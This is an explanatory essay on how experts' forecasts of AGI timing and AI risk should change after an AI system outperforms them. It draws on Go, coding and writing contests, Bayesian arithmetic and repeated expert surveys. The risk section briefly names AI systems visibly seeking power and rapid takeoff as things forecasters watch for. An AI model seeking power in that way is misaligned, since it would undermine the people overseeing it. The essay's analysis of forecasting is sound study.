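# How expert forecasts shift after being personally outperformed by an AI system

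## What counts as being outperformed, and what kind of forecast could it change?

In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, told his readers that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that he now thought AI forecasters were close to human performance.

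Public debate about the future of artificial intelligence relies heavily on expert opinion. Journalists, officials and companies ask researchers and professionals when AI will reach general human ability, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and how likely it is to do serious harm. AI systems have started to beat many of these experts, or their colleagues, at the work that made them experts. Does that experience change their forecasts? If so, by how much, and is the change justified? No known study isolates the effect of a personal defeat on AGI forecasts, so any answer has to draw on surveys, interviews and experiments that each address part of the question.

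*Personal outperformance* is any case in which an AI system does better than an expert, or the expert's peers, at work in the expert's specialty. Experts' experiences of it vary a good deal.

### Four ways of being beaten

Losing a direct contest is the clearest way to be outperformed. Lee Sedol, one of the great players of the board game Go, lost a match to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. In an interview in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he recalled that his "entire world was collapsing" after the defeat. A contest has a named loser and rules that both sides accepted beforehand, which leaves little room for excuses. Even so, an AI may outperform only some of the entrants. At a world programming final in 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat a model from OpenAI, which finished ahead of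 the other eleven finalists. After the 2026 event, Dębiak wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors", according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

Experts can also be outperformed more privately, in a blind test. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative-writing programmes, and asked them to write short passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three language models did the same assignment. The writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which were human. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers trained models further on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the models' passages 62% of the time. The writers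 had not lost in public, but they had judged the passages themselves, so they could not easily dismiss the result as bad judging. Twenty-one of them later gave interviews about learning what they had chosen, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI prose from human prose.

Far more experts will only see AI beat their peers on a test of their own subfield. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports such a case. The institute had asked biologists, biosecurity experts and skilled generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and most said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. A virologist who reads that result without having taken the test can tell herself that she would have scored higher or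 that the questions leave out what matters in the lab. This kind of exposure is the least personal but reaches the most experts, because a test result bears on a whole profession rather than only the dozen or so people who lose a contest.

An expert may also see AI solve a problem that he or she has worked on. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a question for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes ten extra runs of that OpenAI model. In one of them, it became the first model to solve Naskręcki's problem. NDTV quoted his reaction from March 2026, "my personal move 37 or more", a reference to AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee. He had curated the problem for years, so the experience was about as personal as Lee's. It is less clear that the model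 *outperformed* him, since it took several tries to reach an answer he already had. In the same round of tests, a version of the model solved another problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had never seen that paper, and so has more reason to feel outperformed at searching the literature than at mathematics.

How much a defeat upsets an expert is therefore a poor guide to how much the expert can learn from it. A test result that nobody takes personally may be better evidence about AI than a single solved problem that upsets the person who wrote it.

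### What a defeat could change

An expert who has just lost might revise any of four beliefs:

- what AI can do now, in the expert's own line of work
- when AI will surpass the whole profession, including its best members
- when AGI will arrive
- how great the risk from AI is

A view on one of these questions doesn't commit a person to a view on the others, though people often conflate them. De Neufville's essay is about the present ability of AI forecasters. It also calls their remaining weaknesses "probably not insurmountable", which is a view about where his field is heading. It gives no date for AGI or estimate of danger, and nothing in it commits him to either.

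Lee left the game convinced that people could no longer compete with computers at Go, so his first two beliefs had shifted as far as they could. Yet *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (Jo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he told an audience of executives that "conviction, philosophy and narrative are things only humans have". This remark is not a forecast and does not show what year he would give for AGI, but it does suggest that someone can accept that machines have surpassed humans in his own profession and still believe that much remains unique to humans.

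There is nothing inconsistent in that, and the definition of AGI shows why. In a survey of spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the years in which AI passes that bar in each occupation. If cost is not the obstacle, the AGI date is the latest of them:

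T(AGI) = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, …)

Suppose a translator expects AI to meet the bar in translation in 2032 and in running a company in 2048. After an AI system outperforms her, she moves her translation date to 2026. If she dates AGI by the last occupation to meet the bar, her AGI date is still 2048. She would have to change it only if translation had been the last occupation. Her defeat may also be evidence about when AI could run a company, but that takes a further argument.

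Risk is a separate matter again, and much depends on how the question runs. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers to assume that machines better than humans at every task will exist at some point, and then to say how probable various outcomes would be. Someone can bring the arrival of such machines forward by a decade and leave that answer alone. The respondents as a group did roughly this between 2022 and 2023, when their date came 13 years closer and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. A question about harm by a fixed year behaves differently, because the timing is built into it. If a certain harm needs a certain capability, then

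P(harm by 2035) = P(capability by 2035) × P(harm by 2035, given the capability)

If an expert raises the first factor from 20% to 40% and keeps the second at 5%, their estimate of the overall risk doubles from 1% to 2%, even though they think the technology is no more dangerous than before.

### Reading the numbers

A forecast of when AI will reach some level is known in the field as a *timeline*. The commonest way to state one is a median year, the year by which the forecaster thinks it as likely as not that the thing will have happened. The other way is to fix a date and give a probability, say 30% by 2035. A median on its own hides a lot. Two people can both say 2050 while one of them sees a fair chance of AGI within ten years and the other sees almost none, and a defeat could raise that early chance without shifting the median at all. (Confusingly, "the median expert" means something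 else: the middle answer when researchers line up everyone's answers in order.)

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. An even chance overall requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional probability reached 75% in 2065, so a straight line from 50% in 2050 puts the unconditional median around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions, but a reader who misses the condition would put the median about seven years too early.

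Wording can matter more than that. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers using two question formats. They asked some how many years it would take until machines had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of outdoing humans at every task, and others for the probability after fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The forecast time until a 50% chance was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. Anyone who answered in one format before being outperformed by a machine and in the other afterwards could seem to have changed their forecast by 17 years even if their beliefs had stayed the same.

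The same survey contains an even larger gap. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations are more or less bundles of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they aren't. One difference is that people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. If thinking of a job that is hard to automate makes people give later dates, thinking of one that AI has just mastered might make them give earlier dates. Being outperformed would then change their forecasts, but with little reasoning behind the change.

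Forecasts of AGI can also be confusing because people define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, collects a range of definitions. Some require a system to do most jobs about as well as a typical person, while others require it to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, or to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The paper also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it visibly affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. An expert who loses to a company's unreleased model learns something about when the capability first exists, but very little about when it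 will reach ordinary products or visibly affect society.

### The study nobody has run

To settle the matter properly, researchers would recruit experts in one specialty and record, with a date, what each of them believed on all four points. They would then arrange for some of the experts to lose to an AI system, and afterward ask everyone the same questions again in the same words.

The dated forecast matters because people are bad at remembering what they used to think, and tend to recall something close to what they think now. Asking the same people twice gives a *within-person change*, which a fresh sample cannot. And the study needs comparable experts who were not beaten, because news about AI reaches everyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their expectation of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale of technological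 importance that stops at 10, from 7.86 to 8.06. Nobody had arranged a defeat for them. The effect of losing is whatever remains after subtracting that sort of drift:

effect = (change among the beaten) − (change among the unbeaten)

If mathematicians who were beaten by an AI move their AGI forecasts six years earlier, and colleagues who weren't beaten move theirs four years earlier, the defeat accounts for two of the six years. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign who competes against the AI, since volunteers probably already hold unusual views about AI.

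Existing studies cover parts of this question. Grace and colleagues asked about both risk and when AGI-like systems would arrive, but they compared separate samples from similar pools of researchers and did not follow individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel follows individuals, but its published results do not separate those whom AI had outperformed from the rest. The institute's biosecurity study asked people how their risk estimates would change if AI matched the virologists, but they may not revise their estimates as they said they would when it happens.

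*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, comes closest to the full before-and-after design. It studied a trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Before the results were known, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on past questions) gave forecasts. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecast again, knowing the results, and their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But the models helped novices less than most people had predicted, and no expert was outperformed. The study also had no group that stayed uninformed, and participants saw one another's forecasts as well as the results, so the small drop may not be due to the results alone.

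*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) does have a proper comparison group. It reports an experiment with 1,736 respondents, almost all of them German tax advisers. Everyone estimated what share of the core work in four tax occupations a machine could already do. A random three-quarters then saw official estimates for some or all of those occupations, which were nearly always higher than their own, and everyone estimated again. The control group's estimates barely changed. Those who saw all four figures raised their estimates by about 13 percentage points for tax clerks and 9 for tax advisers. But for their own occupation, the measured learning rate, meaning how far the new figure displaced what a person already believed, was indistinguishable from zero. Brüll and colleagues take this to mean that views about tax advisers hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with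 an average rise of nine points. Advisers may have raised their estimates by a similar amount wherever they started. In any case, they saw only statistics, not a machine doing their job better than they could, and nobody asked them about AGI.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon had the opposite problem. The experience was personal for their writers, but the interviews took place only afterwards, with no earlier forecasts for comparison and no control group that hadn't yet been told which passages were AI-written. They could easily have asked all 28 writers for an AGI date and a risk estimate before the judging, told a random half which passages were AI-written, and asked everyone again before telling the rest. With 14 writers in each group, only a large effect would have been detectable.

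## How far should a defeat in one field move a forecast about AI in general?

Even if someone ran that experiment and found that the beaten writers had brought their AGI dates forward by five years more than the others, we wouldn't know whether they had panicked, learned something or moved too little. To judge that, we need a standard for how much a reasonable person should change their forecast. The usual standard comes from Thomas Bayes, a British clergyman whose essay on chance appeared in 1764, after his death.

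### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds: the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out a version of the rule that amounts to this:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

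The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose an expert puts the probability of AGI within ten years at 20%, and this year an AI system overtakes her at her specialty. She thinks this was 80% likely if AGI is that near and 40% likely if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Her odds double from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises her probability to 33%.

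The calculation doesn't include how upset she is, and the ratio doesn't depend on where she started. A colleague at 5% who accepts the same ratio should go to 9.5%, and one at 50% should go to 67%. A researcher who measured their changes in percentage points would record 4.5 for the first and 17 for the second, and might conclude that the second had taken the defeat much harder, even though both gave the evidence the same weight.

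People rarely write down beforehand how far a result would move their forecasts, but the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano did. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils in which he had once competed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, gave it at least 16%. Christiano added that a gold medal might raise his probability of "transformative" AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, from 25% to 40%. That would double the odds from one-third to two-thirds, a likelihood ratio of 2. A silver or bronze would not have changed his forecast. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that he had lost the bet.

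### How closely is the specialty tied to everything else?

The figures 0.8 and 0.4 depend on how much the expert thinks their work has in common with the rest of human ability. Another expert might think AI will master her specialty soon whether or not AGI is close. If she puts the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.7, the ratio is only 1.14 and her forecast goes from 20% to about 22%. A third expert might believe that only general intelligence could do his job. If he puts the probability at 0.5 if AGI is near and 0.02 if it isn't, the ratio is 25 and one defeat should move his forecast from 20% to about 86%.

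According to Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored and ask to talk about poetry. In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter gave up his premise rather than conclude that general intelligence had arrived. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, in a report that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now believed that a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

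Hofstadter had a decent reason for this, although it looks like *reclassification*, the habit of deciding that a task was never central to intelligence once a machine has mastered it. Deep Blue could produce superb moves but, as Davis points out, could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?" Its success showed only that a machine with no other abilities could play chess at that level, and there is no reason to expect such machines to be more common in a world close to AGI than in one far from it.

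A more careful version of the 1979 forecast would have allowed for the theory being wrong. Suppose the expert is 90% sure that his task needs general intelligence, and thinks that if it doesn't, AI has a 0.5 chance of overtaking him whether or not AGI is near. The probability of defeat without AGI nearby is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. The likelihood ratio drops from 25 to about 7, and the forecast rises to 65% instead of 86%, so 10% doubt about the theory removes about a third of the update.

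Expert forecasts about AI deserve at least some doubt. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate who worked on early chess programs, forecast in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within a decade. He later said he hadn't understood that computer chess would rely mostly on brute-force calculation. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, recalls telling his introductory AI class that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. Deep Blue won its rematch with Kasparov the year after he taught that class.

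Today's language models are much less narrow than Deep Blue, and test results suggest that their abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how models rank on different tests, where a correlation of 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) attributes 79.4% of the variation in leading models' scores to a single underlying dimension. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five tests, although one coding test and one test of hard general knowledge were almost uncorrelated.

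These numbers don't support a large likelihood ratio. Part of the correlation only reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, because the newer ones are better at nearly everything. The correlations also compare models only with other models. A system that is unusually good at virology is probably good at programming by AI standards, but the correlations don't show how either skill compares with a person's. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which tries to put people and AI systems on one scale, runs into tests that are trivial for humans and hard for AI. If AGI requires AI to master every occupation, tasks of that kind could determine when it arrives, and a defeat in another field may reveal little about them.

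### When defeat is old news

AI beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and has since beaten leading programmers in competition and matched top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. An expert who has watched this happen in several fields close to her own should expect AI to overtake her too, whether AGI is five years away or thirty. If she puts the probability of being overtaken at 0.98 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.03, and her forecast of AGI in five years rises from 20% to 20.5%. Her own defeat may upset her badly, but it should barely change her forecast because she had already taken the earlier defeats into account.

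Once a specialist of average skill has read that a model outscores 95% of specialists on a fair test, they learn almost nothing more about AI by taking the test and losing.

A related mistake is to add up several defeats as if they were independent. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that taking logarithms of the odds lets you add pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. In base 2, a likelihood ratio of 2 is one bit. Five defeats worth one bit each would multiply the odds by 32 and raise a 20% forecast to 89%. But you have to estimate each ratio given the defeats before it. If one new model overtakes translators, copy-editors and technical writers in the same month, the translators' defeat may be worth a full bit, and the other two perhaps a tenth of a bit each.

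### What if she hadn't lost?

In the first example the expert gave a 20% chance to AGI within ten years. Before the year began, her overall probability of being overtaken was

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48

So there was a 52% chance that she would get through the year unbeaten, which would also have been evidence. In that case, her forecast should have fallen to (0.2 × 0.2) / 0.52, or about 7.7%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is her original 20%: 0.48 × 33.3% + 0.52 × 7.7% = 20%.

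This always holds, and LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, calls it *Conservation of expected evidence*. If an event would raise your forecast, its absence has to lower it. The movements needn't be the same size, since a small chance of a big rise can balance a large chance of a small fall. These are the same four experts, all starting at 20%:

| View of the specialty | Chance of defeat if AGI is near / if not | Overall chance of defeat | Forecast if beaten | Forecast if not beaten |
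|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately tied to general ability | 0.8 / 0.4 | 48% | 33% | 7.7% |
| Loosely tied | 0.8 / 0.7 | 72% | 22% | 14% |
| Impossible without general intelligence | 0.5 / 0.02 | 12% | 86% | 11% |
| Next in a long line of defeats | 0.98 / 0.95 | 96% | 20.5% | 9% |

The expert in the last row has seen AI beat experts in every neighbouring field, so she would be more surprised to go unbeaten for another year than to lose. If she did go unbeaten, she should cut her forecast by more than half.

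Christiano's figures easily pass the test. He gave the gold medal only an 8% chance, so a possible rise of 15 points if AI won it had to be balanced by a fall of just over one point, to 23.7%, if it never did.

The rule also suggests checking whether experts who expected to lose to an AI by now, and haven't, have moved their AGI forecasts later. Few people interview these experts. Interviewers seek out those who have just lost, many of whom say that it changed their minds. If the experts who lost have brought their AGI dates forward and the others have not pushed theirs back, the profession's forecasts are drifting earlier whatever happens.

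### Carlsmith on the shock you could see coming

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a pattern he noticed in himself, in which people fully expect AI to improve but become much more worried when they meet the improved system. This raises the question of what they learned from seeing an improvement they already expected.

Carlsmith answers that they had accepted it intellectually but not at a gut level. In one of his examples, researchers put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith looked at a picture of the town, he felt it had become more likely that he was living in a simulation himself, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

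He shows what goes wrong with an example about a future model, GPT-6. Someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". Before its release, they put the chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final) at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. Then the model arrives, it is as smart as they expected, and they now put the chance at 50%. If 50% is the right reaction, their earlier estimate should have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

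The same arithmetic applies to the expert in the first example. Suppose she loses, which she had given a 48% chance, and raises her forecast from 20% to 60%, although the rule supports a rise only to 33%. If she would stand by the 60% on reflection, her forecast before the defeat should have been about 33%. Otherwise, 60% is too high.

Carlsmith also derives a limit on how much anyone can expect their forecast to rise. You should never think there is more than a one-in-*x* chance that your probability will one day be *x* times as high. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 1% has to be at least 50% sure of never reaching 2%, and 90% sure of never reaching 10%. He used this kind of reasoning to find a problem in his own 2021 report, which put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant AI systems by then at 65%. Together these implied that, if he saw machines that outperformed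 people at science and strategy, he would still be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He didn't believe he would be, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

Carlsmith himself raises the objection that a feeling about something close at hand may be worse evidence than a calm judgement made from a distance. For example, a nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem far more likely once she has boarded, but it would be silly to raise her estimate in advance. He still generally trusts his later self, because that self has seen more. The choice is harder for a newly beaten expert because she has seen more but is also hurt, and her probabilities alone don't show which of the two changed her forecast.

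It can also be rational to expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, who imagines a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign marking the river as safe a mile before the spot where the waterfall would be. You will probably see no sign there and raise your estimate to 10%. A person who thinks AGI is likely and probably harmless should likewise expect to get more worried before feeling relieved. But the rise in this example is only two percentage points, so it does not justify a jump to 50%.

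A reader of the essay added an objection from economics. When a trend changes slowly and nobody knows its true pace, sensible forecasters can be surprised in the same direction many times in a row, as seems to have happened with interest rates in financial markets. If AI progress is like that, the fact that forecasts keep getting shorter doesn't prove that forecasters ignored what they knew.

Real people also don't have a probability for everything they might one day see. Carlsmith grants this, and warns against using the rule to defend an old number. If someone once put the risk at a tiny fraction of 1% and now thinks it is 20%, the old number may simply have been bad, and the best response is to say "oops". The arithmetic can show that two forecasts are inconsistent, but deciding which one to drop takes some other argument.

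### What losing can teach that a score can't

An expert can often learn things from a defeat that she couldn't have read in a table of results, such as how good the AI's work was. Test scores have no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small rise in a score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* similarly argued that an AI might win gold by brute force if none of that year's problems needed much creativity, in which case the medal would mean little. A mathematician who reads the solutions can tell whether the AI relied on creativity or brute force.

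In the game Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1996, the computer offered him a pawn for no immediate return. He called it a "wonderful and extremely human move" in TIME's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, and said it was his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. His adviser, Frederick Friedel, thought he could "smell" the beginning of intelligence. The philosopher John Searle replied that he could say the same of his pocket calculator. Kasparov's expertise in chess made him an excellent judge of the sacrifice, but it gave him no special insight into how the computer had come up with it or what else the computer could do.

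A large update is also best justified when a defeat disproves a specific theory about what AI lacks. Hofstadter is again an example, though he had watched AI advance rather than lost to it himself. From around 1960 he had thought of computers as rigid, and he felt it would take hundreds of years to make them fluid enough to resemble a mind. Deep Blue was consistent with that belief because it was itself extremely rigid. Systems that could translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry contradicted it. In a 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing. Asked how soon AI would eclipse humanity, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

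His long timeline had rested largely on machines' lack of fluidity, so it made sense to abandon it when they became fluent. The size of the change is harder to defend, because losing his reason for "centuries" didn't give him a reason for "five years", and his own answer suggests that he knew this.

Hofstadter was also astonished that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could produce anything like deep thinking. Readers of the transcript pointed out that a language model takes in each word it has just produced before choosing the next, which is a kind of loop. If they are right, the theory that thought requires loops may still hold, and Hofstadter was wrong only about whether the machine had one. Before abandoning a theory because of a defeat, an expert would do well to check that the winning system really lacks the feature that is essential under that theory.

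### Risk moves by a different route

A forecast of catastrophe by a fixed date depends partly on when AGI arrives, so a defeat can raise it even if the expert thinks AGI is no more dangerous than before. If the expert in the first example puts the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 10%, her risk estimate rises from 2% (20% × 10%) to 3.3% (33% × 10%).

For forecasts about more distant dates, even that effect can disappear. In spring 2023 researchers brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group). Their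 final probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20% respectively. If the sceptics became certain that such AI was coming and changed nothing else, their 0.12% would rise only to about 0.13%, so nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after such AI arrives.

That helps to explain why progress in many AI capabilities was a weak candidate when the project's participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about catastrophe. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power, and the worried group cared more about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. By this standard, a virologist's defeat should change a risk estimate more than a translator's. *Conditional trees* describes interviews with 24 experts and superforecasters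 to find questions that bear on human extinction from AI. The resulting questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

A defeat might still change the expert's estimate of the danger given AGI. She could raise it because earlier AGI would leave less time for alignment research. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. He calls these estimates very uncertain. If the expert adopts his rate and brings her AGI forecast forward by six years, her estimate of the danger given AGI rises from 10% to 16%, and her estimate of the overall risk after the defeat is 5.3% instead of 3.3%.

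The suddenness of the defeat may also matter. Christiano wrote that an AI winning an olympiad gold would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to about 50%. A hard takeoff is a very rapid climb to powerful AI, which would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes. An expert overtaken in one sudden jump has more reason to worry about this than one who watched AI catch up over a decade.

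An expert who loses to an AI may also have reasons to lower her forecast of AI risk. McAleese notes that alignment research becomes more useful as AGI gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are working on the right kind of system, and that urgency attracts more researchers. An earlier AGI might also have less stockpiled computing power to exploit, known as a hardware overhang, which could make the jump in capabilities less abrupt. And if the system that outperformed the expert also followed its instructions and flagged its own mistakes, that is some evidence against the idea that capable systems are hard to control, though only weak evidence about far more capable systems.

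Some experts will revise their view of AI's dangers because the defeat prompts them to read about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least worried about catastrophe. Reading might make people worry, or worried people might read more, and a survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

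A shorter timeline need not mean a higher estimate of risk, because other influences can lower that estimate. If an expert's chance of AGI within ten years rises from 20% to 33% while her estimate of the danger given AGI falls from 10% to 6%, her overall estimate of risk stays at about 2%.

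## Do repeated surveys show experts changing their forecasts?

Surveys rarely ask the same experts the same question about AI twice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier surveys and found only two analyses that compared AI experts' answers with their own earlier ones. Both followed up on the same 2016 survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its own panel, LEAP, in June 2025 to try to do better. It plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years. The first three rounds, or waves, drew 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and typically spend 44 minutes on each, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls.

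### One question, asked twice

In the first wave, in summer 2025, panellists divided 100% among six levels of impact that AI might have on society by the end of 2040. The levels come from the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver modelled on the scale for earthquakes:

- Level 5: technology of the month, such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper
- Level 6: technology of the year, such as the video recorder
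- Level 7: technology of the decade, such as credit cards or social media
- Level 8: technology of the century, such as electricity or cars
- Level 9: technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution
- Level 10: an event that alters the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans

The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the impact rather than adding a fixed amount. A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability they give each one. Someone who puts 30% on Level 7, 40% on Level 8 and 30% on Level 9 has an expected level of 8.0. Moving 20 percentage points from Level 7 to Level 8 raises it to 8.2.

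In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its opening survey wave for the first time, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean answer rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' mean rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's rose by 0.07.

Most of the change in experts' forecasts was towards the middle of the scale. The share who thought Level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Experts' average estimate of the chance of something at least as big as the Industrial Revolution barely changed, going from 32% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, counting everyone who answered each time.

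Individuals' forecasts moved much more than the averages. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. One level on the scale separates credit cards from electricity. If those percentages describe the 264, about 40 people made large moves up and 29 made large moves down. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur almost a quarter of the time.

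Some of these people had presumably learned something, but others may just have answered a very hard question differently nine months later, without clearly remembering their first answer. It is hard to tell the two apart without knowing how much the same panellists' answers would vary over, say, a week. The experts' average rise is still probably real. The 74/15/11 split suggests that individual changes have a standard deviation of about 0.9 of a level. The panel had only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 must be experts, and with that many people chance alone would rarely shift the average by more than about 0.12 of a level.

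This question is an odd choice for the first repeat, though. Murphy and colleagues reward accurate forecasts on most questions, but they told panellists that they would never resolve this one because it is "inherently subjective", so no panellist can turn out to be wrong. They offered prizes for well-argued reasons instead. The question is also about AI's effect on society, so a programmer who loses to a coding model might think much more highly of AI's abilities and still keep the same answer because she expects companies to adopt it slowly.

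About a third of the experts and superforecasters from the first three waves are also missing from the comparison. People who keep answering a monthly survey about AI may follow AI news more closely than those who drop out.

### Did superforecasters move because AI was catching up with them?

The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, while AI was approaching their own skill level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. The superforecasters may have taken AI more seriously because it had nearly matched them.

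But the difference between the two groups may be due to chance. There are so few superforecasters that, if their answers vary as much as everyone else's, a gap of 0.19 between the groups' shifts would arise by chance at least one time in seven.

Superforecasters also started lower. They were 0.36 of a level below the experts in 2025 and 0.17 below in 2026. Starting lower doesn't by itself make people move much further. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance to Level 8 or above and a superforecaster gives 50%. If both accept evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the expert rises to 69% and the superforecaster to 60%, changes of nine and ten points. But superforecasters had a reason to close the gap that experts lacked. The institute published the first results in November 2025, so superforecasters could see that people who knew more about AI expected more of it. Good forecasters move towards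 specialists when they notice such a difference, whether or not a bot has outperformed them.

The timing is also less clear than it looks. According to de Neufville, the panellists gave their second answers two months before the institute announced, in July 2026, that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters. Many superforecasters follow bot tournaments and would have expected this, but nobody asked them whether they had.

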